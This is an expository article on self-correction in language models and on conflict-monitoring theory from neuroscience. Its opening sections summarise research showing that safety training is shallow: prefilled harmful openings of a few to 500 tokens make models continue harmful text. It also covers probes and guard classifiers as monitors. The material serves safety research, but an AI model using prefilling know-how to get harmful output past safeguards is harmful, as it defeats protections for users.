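# Conflict monitoring and self-correction in language models

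## What a language model needs in order to correct itself mid-answer

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Self-correction means detecting and repairing a fault in its own answer. The hardest case is an answer still in progress, when harmful or wrong text has begun to appear and the model would have to stop, withdraw the text or change course. Neuroscientists have studied a related problem in people. According to one theory, the brain measures *conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, and tightens control when conflict is high. In a language model, conflict would be an internal judgement against an output together with a tendency to produce it. It is not yet known whether a model needs a *conflict monitor*, a mechanism that measures this conflict.

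*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes how two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B model respond to a request for a manifesto urging union workers to protest violently and destroy company property. Both begin by agreeing. The first opens with "Certainly!", announces the manifesto and then writes it. The second gets as far as "Sure," and then emits a special reset marker. The surrounding software discards the opening, and the model asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

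The first version continues because of how these models write. They produce text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the user's request and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it, and repeats the step. This procedure never removes a token. Once "Certainly! Here is a manifesto" has been written, every later step depends on it, and in ordinary writing an opening like that is usually followed by what it promises.

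A language model computes *hidden states*, vectors of numbers for each token at each layer of the network, as it turns text into next-token probabilities. Researchers read these vectors with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as harmfulness. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) probed four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Given only the hidden state of the first reasoning token, the probe predicted fairly well whether the model would eventually comply or refuse. A control given only the token itself did little better than chance. Such a probe detects a *refusal signal*, which may not coincide with a *harmfulness signal*, one that indicates that a request or an answer is harmful.

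Language models learn to refuse through training. Developers first train a *base model* on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text but not to refuse reliably. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

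### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) at Princeton and Google DeepMind studied how far into an answer safety training reaches. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open models of the time, with their base models, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Without a supplied opening, the base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, so the first few words of a refusal were enough to make the untrained models look nearly safe.

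That made it possible that safety training had done little more than supply those words. To check, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer and ran the trained and the base model along it, token by token. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

D(k) = Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and p and q are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model assign to v, given the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence is zero where the two models' predictions agree and grows the more training has changed them. It was high on the first few tokens and much lower after that, so deeper into a harmful answer the trained model predicted the continuation much as the base model did. The trained models' rate of harmful answers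 rose from near zero to over 50% when their answers were started with longer harmful openings.

Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*. Ordinary testing misses it because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can set the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The product is then 0, so the model passes every test in which it chooses its own first token.

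Part of the explanation lies in the training data. People who write example answers do not naturally write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the later tokens of a refusal also add little to learning, because a base model given the start of a refusal can already finish it. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position, which is used to update the network, stays below C√(2ε), where C is a constant. For ε = 0.02, that limit is a fifth of C. In the paper's measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions for both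 refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C itself, so it adds no restriction, and the derivation is better read as an account of the tendency than as a proof about these models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive learning signal from many terms of the training objective because they influence every later prediction, while late tokens contribute only to their own terms.

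Safety training can also affect later tokens if developers design it to. Qi and colleagues gave the trained Llama 256 further examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This raised the divergence on later tokens. When an answer began with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, while general usefulness fell slightly. *SAVeR²* (2026) repeats the divergence measurement on a model whose safety training works through its reasoning, and finds high divergence throughout the answer on safety questions and low divergence on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), where the model learns to assess a conversation before it decides, the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

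In late 2025, models in general use still could not reliably correct themselves mid-answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 tokens of harmful text were enough to cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, in models as recent as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Models that reason before answering have room to reconsider, but Ri and colleagues found that they rarely switched between refusing and complying after the first fifth of the reasoning, even where the later text read like deliberation.

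### Four jobs

Suppose the first Llama had caught itself partway through the manifesto. Four things would have had to happen:

1. Judge the output. Some internal state would have to register that the text so far is harmful.
2. Compare that judgement with what the model is producing. A judgement of "harmful" calls for no action if the model is already refusing, and for urgent action if the next paragraph is on its way.
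3. Intervene, by stopping, withdrawing the text or steering it elsewhere.
4. Adjust later behaviour, for instance by answering the rest of the conversation with more caution.

Psychology has a coarser version of this division. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess and regulate their own processing, splits the subject into monitoring, which includes judging and comparing, and control, which includes intervening and adjusting. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), drawing on the psychologists Nelson and Narens, stresses that either can occur without the other. A system may receive accurate information about its errors and change nothing. Or it may apply a blanket policy without telling good outputs from bad, as a model would if it refused every question containing the word "poison".

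In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems and collected their wrong solutions. In separate trials, Li then asked each model either to say whether its solution was correct or to check and repair it. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 82% of its 168 errors and repaired 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10% of its 148 errors and repaired 29%. A model can evidently repair a mistake that it does not report, perhaps just by solving the problem again. Li ran the repair step only on wrong solutions, so the figures don't show how many correct answers the same request would have spoiled.

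Being able to detect a problem from a model's hidden states does not guarantee a way to correct it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studies how models respond to questions about things that do not exist. It reports a direction in the hidden states (a particular weighted combination of the numbers) that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones. Pushing the hidden states along this direction barely increased refusals and made the fabrication worse. A different direction did produce refusals but was a weak detector. However, turning the first direction only 15 degrees towards the second raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test.

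### What "dedicated" could mean

The question of whether a model needs a *dedicated* mechanism for these jobs has at least three versions, one for each sense of "dedicated."

A dedicated mechanism can be a separate module, such as Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Because it does its own computation, it can reach a different result from the model it monitors. But it also uses extra memory and time, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues point out that the delay can make it flag an answer only after the user has received it.

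The monitor can also be a separate readout of the same network, such as a probe on the hidden states with a rule that stops generation when the probe's score is high. This takes little extra computation, since the model has already done most of it. However, no probe can detect a fault that leaves no trace in the hidden states.

Self-correction may also be a learned behavior, without a separate component added for monitoring. The Llama model that withdrew its "Sure," works this way, producing the reset marker like any other token. Something inside the network may have come to work as a conflict monitor during training, but one would have to examine the network to find out.

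Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested all three on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place. On one standard set of harmful requests, the unmodified model refused to continue in 0.4% of cases. After training on recovery examples of the kind Qi and colleagues devised, it refused in 58.1%. Llama Guard blocked 94.6%, and a probe on the model's hidden states caught close to 100%. On this evidence, the trained habit is the weakest of the three, though only one training recipe was tested. These results also cover only harmful text. On MMLU, a benchmark of ordinary exam questions, Llama Guard blocked 13.2% of cases, while the model with the extra training refused 0.3%.

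### Measuring detection

Comparing monitors therefore requires at least two numbers, and the standard way to analyze them in psychology is *signal detection theory*. A monitor scores each answer and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An alarm is a *hit* if the answer is harmful and a *false alarm* if it is acceptable. A harmful answer that raises no alarm is a *miss*.

Take a monitor that scores 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable answers. It raises an alarm on 933 of the harmful ones, which leaves 67 misses, and on 309 of the acceptable ones. To see how good the underlying score is, one converts both rates into z-scores, positions on a standard bell curve, and subtracts. The result is *d-prime*:

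d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.933) − z(0.309) = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0

The rates come from a worked example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). A d′ of 2 means that the average harmful answer scores two standard deviations above the average acceptable one, and a d′ of 0 means that the monitor cannot tell them apart. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false alarms from 309 to 67 and increases misses from 67 to 309, but d′ is still 2.0. The monitor flags fewer answers but is no better or worse at telling the two kinds apart. d′ stays exactly the same only if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not.

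*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require that assumption. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the monitor above, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92, where Φ converts a z-score to a probability. The probes that Ri and colleagues trained on the first reasoning token reached 0.84 to 0.95, so a case that ended in refusal scored higher than one that ended in compliance in roughly 84 to 95 of every 100 pairs.

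AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a model can have a high AUROC and still answer poorly if the threshold it uses is badly placed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether items were valid. The margin between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the items well, with an AUROC of 0.887. But the margins for both valid and invalid items were far on the "yes" side, so the model answered "yes" every time and did no better than chance. Moving the threshold to a single fitted value raised its accuracy to 81% without changing the model.

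## How the brain may use conflict to decide when to exert control

Measures such as d′ and AUROC describe how well a monitor works, but not what it should measure. The best-known proposal for the human brain is that it monitors conflict. This proposal grew out of a gap in older theories of *cognitive control*, the processes that keep a person on task and hold back interfering habits. Those theories described what control does, but not what triggers it. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) objected that this leaves control as a homunculus, a little man in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They wanted to explain how the brain brings in control for a task whose difficulty nobody can know before trying it, adjusts the amount, and withdraws control once practice has made the task easy.

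The brain runs many processes in parallel, and some of them interfere with each other. For example, people who type from dictation while reading aloud do both badly, and sometimes type something they should have spoken. One theory is that control exists to prevent this kind of conflict. If so, conflict is a sign of too little control, and a mechanism could regulate control just by measuring conflict, without access to the correct response.

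### Two tasks and a brain region

In the *Stroop task*, participants name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. RED in red ink is a *congruent* trial and RED in green ink is an *incongruent* one. Reading is so automatic that the word pushes participants towards "red" when the answer is "green", and they respond more slowly on incongruent trials. In the *Eriksen flanker task*, participants see a row of five letters and press one button if the middle letter is S and another if it is H, ignoring the letters on either side. SSSSS is congruent and SSHSS is incongruent. In both tasks, the *congruency effect* is how much slower or less accurate participants are on incongruent trials than on congruent ones.

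Brain scans of people doing such tasks show activity in the *anterior cingulate cortex*, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. By 2001, studies of language, memory, imagery, movement and many other subjects had reported activity there, but researchers did not agree on what the region contributed. Botvinick and colleagues sorted most of these studies into three groups. In the first, people had to override a habit, as in the Stroop task. In the second, they had to choose among several acceptable answers, such as verbs to go with a noun. In the third, they made mistakes. Botvinick and colleagues argued that in all three, incompatible responses are active at the same time. The verb task gives this some support, because the extra cingulate activity disappeared once participants had practised the same list of nouns until their answers were routine, and it returned with a new list.

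### Measuring conflict

To put a number on conflict, Botvinick and colleagues took published computer models of three tasks and added one monitoring unit to each. The models are small networks. Every possible response has its own unit, with an activation that rises as evidence for that response comes in, and the units for incompatible responses inhibit each other through connections with negative weights. The monitoring unit computes the *Hopfield energy* of this response layer:

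E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

In this formula, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of response units i and j, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sums run over all the units in the layer. The connections between rival units have negative weights, so the minus sign makes E positive when two rivals are active together. With only two responses and a weight of −1 in each direction, the double sum counts the pair twice, so E = 2a₁a₂.

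Suppose a participant sees the word RED in green ink. If "green" has an activation of 0.9 and "red" has an activation of 0.1, the conflict is E = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If both activations are 0.6, E = 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. Conflict is four times as high, although total activation is only a fifth higher.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier proposed that a measure of conflict should increase with the strength and number of the competing responses, and be highest when they are equally strong. Energy meets all of these conditions. Berlyne's own measure used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Botvinick and colleagues did not use it because entropy requires probabilities and their models have only activations. Language models produce probabilities, so that objection would not apply to them.

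Both measures miss confident errors. Suppose the participant wrongly says "red" with an activation of 0.9 while "green" is not active at all. Then E = 2 × 0.9 × 0 = 0. Even if "green" has an activation of 0.02, E is only 0.036, a fifth of its value for the confident correct answer above. Swapping the two activations never changes E, so a conflict monitor can't use it to tell a confident error from a confident correct answer.

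Most mistakes in these laboratory tasks do produce conflict, because people make them in haste. In the flanker model, random noise sometimes gives the wrong response a head start. The wrong response then crosses the threshold for action while the network is still processing the letters, and the correct response becomes active a moment later, before the wrong one has died down. Energy therefore peaks just after an error, whereas on difficult correct trials it peaks before the response. Botvinick and colleagues use this late peak to explain the error-related negativity (ERN), a brain potential that follows a mistake within about a tenth of a second. They also cite an experiment in which errors produced no ERN when participants had to wait two seconds before responding, long enough for any competition to settle.

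Conflict can therefore reveal slips, in which the right answer is becoming active, but not errors in which it never does. This matters for a model that is partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that at this point the safety-trained Llama predicted the next token much as a model without safety training did. If refusal is no longer a likely continuation, a monitor that measured only competition between next tokens would detect little conflict, even if the hidden states clearly marked the text as harmful. The monitor would have to measure conflict between a judgement and an output, but the formula as it stands applies only to rival outputs.

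Energy is one of several measures of conflict. Botvinick and colleagues describe an early example from engineering, in which Pomerleau (1992) trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, the activity of the network's output units formed a bell curve around one steering direction. At a fork, two directions competed and the output no longer fit a bell curve. Pomerleau used the size of the misfit to tell when the network needed outside guidance.

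### From conflict to control

In the first set of simulations, the strength of control was fixed and the monitoring unit only measured conflict. Its activity was higher on incongruent Stroop trials, on word fragments with many possible completions, and on flanker errors, as in the brain scans. Botvinick and colleagues did not adjust any parameters to get this result. In the second set, they let conflict on one trial change the strength of control on the next.

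In the flanker version, a trial begins with attention units that favour the middle letter to some degree. The letters then activate the two response units, which compete until one crosses its threshold. Meanwhile the monitoring unit adds up the energy over the whole trial, which gives E(t) for trial number t. The model uses that total to set control for the next trial:

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

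C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, and α and β convert energy to the scale of control. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value of C carries over, so control changes slowly when λ is close to 1. The new C becomes the input to the attention unit for the middle letter, and the two flanking positions share the rest of a fixed total of 3.

For this task, Botvinick and colleagues used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. Suppose C starts at 2, which leaves 0.5 for each flanking position, and an incongruent trial produces an energy of 0.4 (a made-up value for illustration). Control then rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.4 + 1.08) = 2.42, which leaves 0.29 for each flanking position. If an easy trial with an energy of 0.1 follows, the same rule lowers control to 1.97.

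Control acts on different things in different tasks. In the Stroop model, it strengthens the unit that favours colour naming over reading, and with λ = 0.95 it builds up over many trials. In a model of simple two-way choices, α is negative, so high conflict weakens an input that holds both responses close to their thresholds, and the next responses are slower and more accurate. In all three models, the researchers fixed in advance what control would change, and conflict determined only how strongly. A monitor that passes on a single number could make a language model more cautious, but it could not indicate which sentence to withdraw. The rule also ignores the effort control takes and the benefit it brings. A later theory, the expected value of control, accounts for both.

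With the loop closed, the models reproduced several findings from human experiments:

- In the flanker task, the congruency effect was smaller after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one.
- In the Stroop task, interference from the word shrank as the share of incongruent trials rose from 12.5% to 37.5%, while the advantage of congruent over neutral trials hardly changed.
- After an error in a two-way choice, responses were slower and more accurate for a few trials. Errors with more conflict led to more slowing, in line with the finding that people slow down more after errors with a large ERN.
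- Response times on neighbouring trials resembled each other, and the resemblance faded with distance.

The last result matters because it came from the same parameter settings as the slowing after errors, and earlier work had explained the two separately. However, Botvinick and colleagues chose new values of λ, α and β for each task, so the simulations show only that such a loop could produce human behaviour, which is all the researchers claimed.

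### Does conflict adaptation show control at work?

The first finding on that list has become the main behavioural evidence for the theory. Its usual name is *conflict adaptation*, or, more neutrally, the *congruency sequence effect*. People do better on a conflicting trial if the trial before it was also conflicting. Researchers compute its size from average response times on four kinds of trial:

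adaptation = (cI − cC) − (iI − iC)

The lowercase letter stands for the previous trial and the capital for the current one, with c for congruent and i for incongruent. If incongruent trials take 60 milliseconds longer than congruent ones after a congruent trial, but 35 milliseconds longer after an incongruent trial, adaptation is the difference, 25 milliseconds.

The pattern is widely accepted. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a review of one family of models of these tasks, calls it particularly reliable. But researchers disagree about whether conflict causes it. Schmidt (2014), in *Contingency and congruency switch in the congruency sequence effect*, lists several explanations that involve only learning and memory.

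Repetition between trials could produce a positive adaptation score without any change in control. The simplest flanker task has four displays: SSSSS, HHHHH, SSHSS and HHSHH. When two trials in a row are both congruent or both incongruent, either the whole display repeats or every letter changes. When the type of trial changes, either the target or the flankers repeat, but not both. For example, going from SSSSS to SSHSS keeps the flankers and replaces the target. If people store each display together with their response, a partial repetition will call up a memory that no longer fits and slow them down. That would lengthen response times on cI and iC trials, the two kinds on which the type changes, and so make the adaptation score positive.

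Researchers can avoid repetitions by using more colours or letters, but this tends to introduce another regularity. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects*, a 2014 review, describes the problem in the Stroop task. With four colours, pairing words and inks at random would make 25% of trials congruent, but most experimenters keep the share at 50%. The word RED then appears in red ink half the time and in each of the other three inks only a sixth of the time, so the word that participants should ignore helps them predict the ink colour. If they rely on the word more after a trial on which it predicted the colour correctly, the congruency effect will be larger after congruent trials. Schmidt adds that people may also be slower whenever the type of trial changes.

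These objections led to stricter designs. In *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014) built two versions of the Stroop task and one of the flanker task that control for repetition and learned contingencies. They found that the effect could still appear in all three. In *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, Schmidt and Weissman (2014) found robust effects in two experiments with a task in which a distractor comes shortly before the target. This result is especially persuasive because Schmidt is a leading critic of the conflict account.

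These two confounds therefore don't fully explain adaptation, but it doesn't follow that conflict triggers it. Schmidt and Weissman point out that response conflict, what the participant expects next, or the unpleasantness of a hard trial could trigger the proposed adjustments of attention. *Even with time, conflict adaptation is not made of expectancies* accepts that behaviour adapts to the previous trial but argues that deliberately reconfiguring control is "more an exception than the rule". In *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?*, Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche (2015) note that the usual experiments manipulate how often and in what order trials occur, which gives people plenty to learn that has nothing to do with conflict.

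On another view, the two sides need not compete. *The role of temporal predictability for early attentional adjustments after conflict* (2017) treats learning as the mechanism of control, and its experiments deliberately left in opportunities for learning. If that is right, a system can become more careful after a difficult case without a separate part that measures difficulty. So if a language model became more cautious after a conflicting request, that alone would not show that it contains a conflict monitor.

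### Whether adaptation depends on the cingulate

The theory holds that the anterior cingulate detects conflict and passes the result on, while other regions exert control. A rival view held that the cingulate itself exerts control, and Botvinick and colleagues describe two imaging experiments that tested the two views. In a Stroop experiment, cingulate activity on incongruent trials was higher in blocks where such trials were rare, which is when people's focus on the ink colour is weakest. In a flanker experiment, it was higher when the incongruent trial followed a congruent one. Both results favour the conflict-detection view, because a region that exerts control should have been more active when control was strong. In later scans by Kerns and colleagues, high cingulate activity on one trial predicted better adaptation on the next, along with more activity in the *dorsolateral prefrontal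 cortex*, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobes that researchers associate with exerting control.

Scans can show that a region is active during a process, but not that the process depends on it. Botvinick and colleagues predicted that damage to the cingulate would reduce conflict adaptation. For a while, the most direct support came from *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation* (Sheth, Mian and colleagues, 2012), which studied six patients who were having a small part of the upper (dorsal) cingulate destroyed to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. During surgery, the patients saw three digits at a time and reported the one that differed from the other two, ignoring its position. Sheth and colleagues recorded 59 single neurons. Those that responded to the display fired more as interference increased, and their firing tracked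 the amount of conflict better than it tracked the number of possible responses.

In four of the patients, Sheth and colleagues repeated the task right after the lesion. Accuracy had not changed, and harder displays still took longer, but the previous trial no longer had an influence. This looks like the predicted result, since the patients had lost only the adjustment from one trial to the next. The neurons' firing fits the theory less well. It increased on high-conflict trials that came after other trials with interference, whereas earlier scans had shown less activity there, as the theory predicts. Sheth and colleagues suggest that scans and electrodes pick up different stages of the processing.

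Sheth and colleagues' study had no control group. In *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015) tested people before and after a 23-minute documentary instead of surgery. Average adaptation fell from 73 to 9 milliseconds in six patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and from 38 to −41 milliseconds in seven students. Practice alone could therefore have produced what Sheth and colleagues saw. The groups were small, and the lesion may still have had some effect, but a comparison before and after surgery can no longer count as evidence that it did. Van Steenbergen and colleagues add that the digit task also does not control for repetition or contingencies.

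*The Regulation of Cognitive Control following Rostral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Lesion* (di Pellegrino, Ciaramelli and Ladavas, 2007) provides better evidence for the theory. Eight patients with damage to the front (rostral) part of the cingulate did a variant of the Simon task, where the position of a stimulus can clash with the side of the correct response. They showed no conflict adaptation and slowed down less after errors. Six patients with damage outside the frontal cortex adapted normally, as did healthy participants, so brain injury in general does not explain the loss. However, in *Impaired conflict adaptation in an emotional task context* (Maier and di Pellegrino, 2012), patients with damage to the same area failed to adapt when they judged the emotion on a face and ignored a word written across it. They adapted normally when they judged the face's gender, although damage to a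 general-purpose monitor should have impaired adaptation in both tasks.

Other lesion studies find no loss of adaptation after cingulate damage. According to the summary in *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts* (2010), Fellows and Farah found that patients with cingulate damage adjusted normally to conflict on the Stroop task and on a task that requires people to withhold a response. Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, used a card-matching task in which one card matched the sample in colour and another in shape. Three patients with cingulate damage showed no significant loss of adaptation, while three with dorsolateral prefrontal damage no longer adapted. The null result would mean little by itself, because it comes from three people whose lesions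 did not overlap, but monkeys with lesions in the corresponding areas had shown the same pattern on the same task. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affects conflict-induced behavioural adaptation*, disturbing the dorsolateral region with a magnetic field from outside the skull also altered adaptation.

The largest study, *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024), provides the strongest evidence against the theory. It mapped Stroop scores against brain damage in 176 patients. Poor scores were associated with damage to the left lateral frontal cortex, and adding information about the cingulate did not improve the prediction. In the same patients, performance on a test of listing words by first letter did depend on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, including the cingulate, so the method could detect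 such effects.

Cipolotti and colleagues conclude that dealing with response conflict does not require the cingulate. However, they measured overall performance, while the theory specifically predicts changes from trial to trial. They reply that damage to the ability to exert control or to adjust it should lower the overall score. This need not be true in the model of Botvinick and colleagues, where cutting the loop leaves control at a constant level, which may be enough on a test made up of one kind of difficult item. The study is strong evidence that people can handle conflict without an intact cingulate, but weaker evidence about how they adjust to it.

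The lesion evidence linking the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to the adjustment is stronger than the lesion evidence linking the cingulate to the detection of conflict. One possible reason is that no single region does the detecting. Botvinick and colleagues considered networks in which rival responses feed a shared pool of inhibitory units, whose activity rises sharply when several rivals are active at once. Most of the measurement would then happen wherever responses compete. They expected the cingulate to collect the results, but a controller could in principle read the pools directly. If it did, damage to any one region would leave most of the monitoring intact.

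## Error signals after a response, and the dispute over what they measure

Conflict theory also has to explain how people notice mistakes they have already made. Someone who presses the wrong key in an experiment usually knows it at once, without any feedback. In the early 1990s, Falkenstein and colleagues and Gehring and colleagues described the error-related negativity (ERN), a brain potential that follows such mistakes. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) developed Botvinick and colleagues' idea that the ERN reflects conflict just after the response. Other researchers think it reflects a mismatch between intention and action, an outcome that is worse than expected, or an attempt to stop the wrong movement. Each explanation requires a different mechanism in a brain or a language model.

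### The signal and its timing

Researchers record the ERN with electrodes on the scalp while people do a task such as the flanker task under time pressure. They align the recordings to the key press and average errors and correct responses separately. On error trials, the voltage over the front and middle of the head turns more negative around the key press, often slightly before it, and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after it. According to *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex*, a review of individual differences in these signals, the ERN also follows errors made with the foot, the voice or the eyes.

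People take much longer to report an error than to correct it. Yeung and colleagues describe a study by Rabbitt in which young adults pressed a special key whenever they noticed a mistake. They reported 79% of their errors, taking about 700 milliseconds to do so. Correcting an error by pressing the correct key took only about 250 milliseconds. Some corrections come within 20 milliseconds of the mistake, which is too soon to detect the error and then plan a new response, so the correct response must already have been in preparation.

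A slower signal, the *error positivity* (Pe), follows the ERN and is strongest towards the back of the scalp. The two signals relate differently to awareness of errors. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked participants to look away from a visual stimulus, who often glanced towards it and corrected themselves without noticing. The ERN was just as large after these unnoticed errors as after noticed ones, whereas the Pe was larger when people knew they had made a mistake. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) studied seven patients with damage to the front part of the cingulate. The patients' early brain response no longer distinguished errors from correct responses normally, but they could still report their errors aloud. So the ERN is neither sufficient nor, it seems, necessary for knowing that one has made a mistake.

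### Conflict after the response

Yeung and colleagues developed this idea using the flanker model from 2001, in which the correct response becomes more active while a hasty wrong one is still active. If the display is HSH and the model responds H too early, attention keeps settling on the middle letter, and activation of the S response grows. In the simulations, the extra conflict on error trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, close to the timing of the ERN.

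The explanation depends on people continuing to process the stimulus after they have responded. Rabbitt and Vyas had found evidence that they do, since people corrected more of their errors when the stimulus stayed on the screen longer.

The simulations also reproduced a result that had seemed to contradict the conflict account. Scheffers and Coles had found a larger ERN after errors on congruent displays, where one would expect less conflict. In a congruent display such as SSS, every letter supports the correct response, so after an error the correct response recovers quickly and competes harder with the wrong one. The ERN also grows when experimenters ask people to value accuracy over speed. Gehring and colleagues had suggested that this happens because errors matter more to people who are trying to be accurate. In the model, stronger attention to the middle letter both prevents errors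 and speeds up recovery from them, so the simulated ERN grows even though nothing in the network represents how much an error matters.

When the first response is correct, further processing only strengthens it, so any conflict should appear before the response. Yeung and colleagues proposed that this earlier conflict produces the *N2*, a negative potential over the same part of the scalp that appears about a quarter of a second after the stimulus. They tested this on 16 students, who judged the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows. The N2 was larger on incongruent trials, and this difference peaked 88 milliseconds before the response, while the ERN peaked 56 milliseconds after it. The model, which had not been fitted to these data, produced the same gap of 144 milliseconds. Students with a larger N2 effect also tended to have a larger ERN, with a correlation of 0.60.

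Two weaknesses remain. The measured ERN was about twice the size of the N2 effect, and the model didn't reproduce that. Yeung and colleagues also estimated that the two potentials came from nearly the same place in the medial frontal cortex, but many arrangements of sources inside the head can produce the same voltages on the scalp.

### Detecting errors from conflict alone

A conflict signal alone isn't enough to identify an error. Yeung and colleagues therefore added a simple detector, which sums the conflict after each response and signals an error when the total passes a threshold. With the model set for accuracy, one threshold caught 75% of errors and gave false alarms on 4.5% of correct responses, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.4. But errors were rare. The model made 90 errors and 910 correct responses in 1,000 trials, so the detector would produce about 68 hits and 41 false alarms,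 and only 62% of its alarms would be right.

Most of the detector's mistakes came from correct trials on which a little conflict remained at the moment of response. When the detector ignored the first six processing steps after the response, about 96 milliseconds, to let this conflict settle, it caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. With the normal settings, under which the model made more errors, the detector caught 92% of them, and more than 80% of its alarms were right. The model had corrected only 63% of those errors. The detector could catch many of the rest, evidently because the correct response became active enough to cause conflict but not enough to trigger a second key press.

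People perform at a similar level. In Rabbitt's experiments, they noticed 80% to 95% of their errors, and 7% to 9% of their error reports were wrong. This similarity shows that conflict would be a good enough cue for detecting errors, but Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the brain uses that cue.

### Intention against action

The older and more common view is that the brain compares the response a person intended with the one they made. *Cognitive Control*, a 2024 review, still describes error monitoring as usually defined this way. On this *comparator* account, the brain keeps a copy of the command it sent to the muscles, works out the correct response by continuing to process the stimulus, and produces the ERN when that response differs from the command.

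The comparator account is close to the conflict account, since both rely on information that arrives after a hasty response. But conflict requires only some activation of the correct response at the time of the signal, while a mismatch requires the correct response to have become the intended one, which presumably means that it is more active than the wrong response. Yeung and colleagues argue that the timing favours conflict, because in their simulations the ERN begins while the wrong response is still more active, and recordings of the brain's preparation for movement show the same order. The comparator account also has trouble explaining the N2, because if response execution triggers the comparison, there should be no related signal before the response.

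Nobody had yet turned the comparator account into a working model, so its predictions were easy to change. The comparison could run continuously, or it could respond to partial errors. Yeung and colleagues note that such changes would bring the account closer to their own theory.

### Worse than expected

Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, connected the ERN to learning from reward. In their theory, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal whether events are turning out better or worse than expected. An error makes the expected outcome worse, dopamine activity dips, and the dip produces the ERN when it reaches the cingulate, which uses it to choose better responses in future. Before any reward arrives, the signal is simply a change in expected value:

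δ = V(after the response) − V(before the response)

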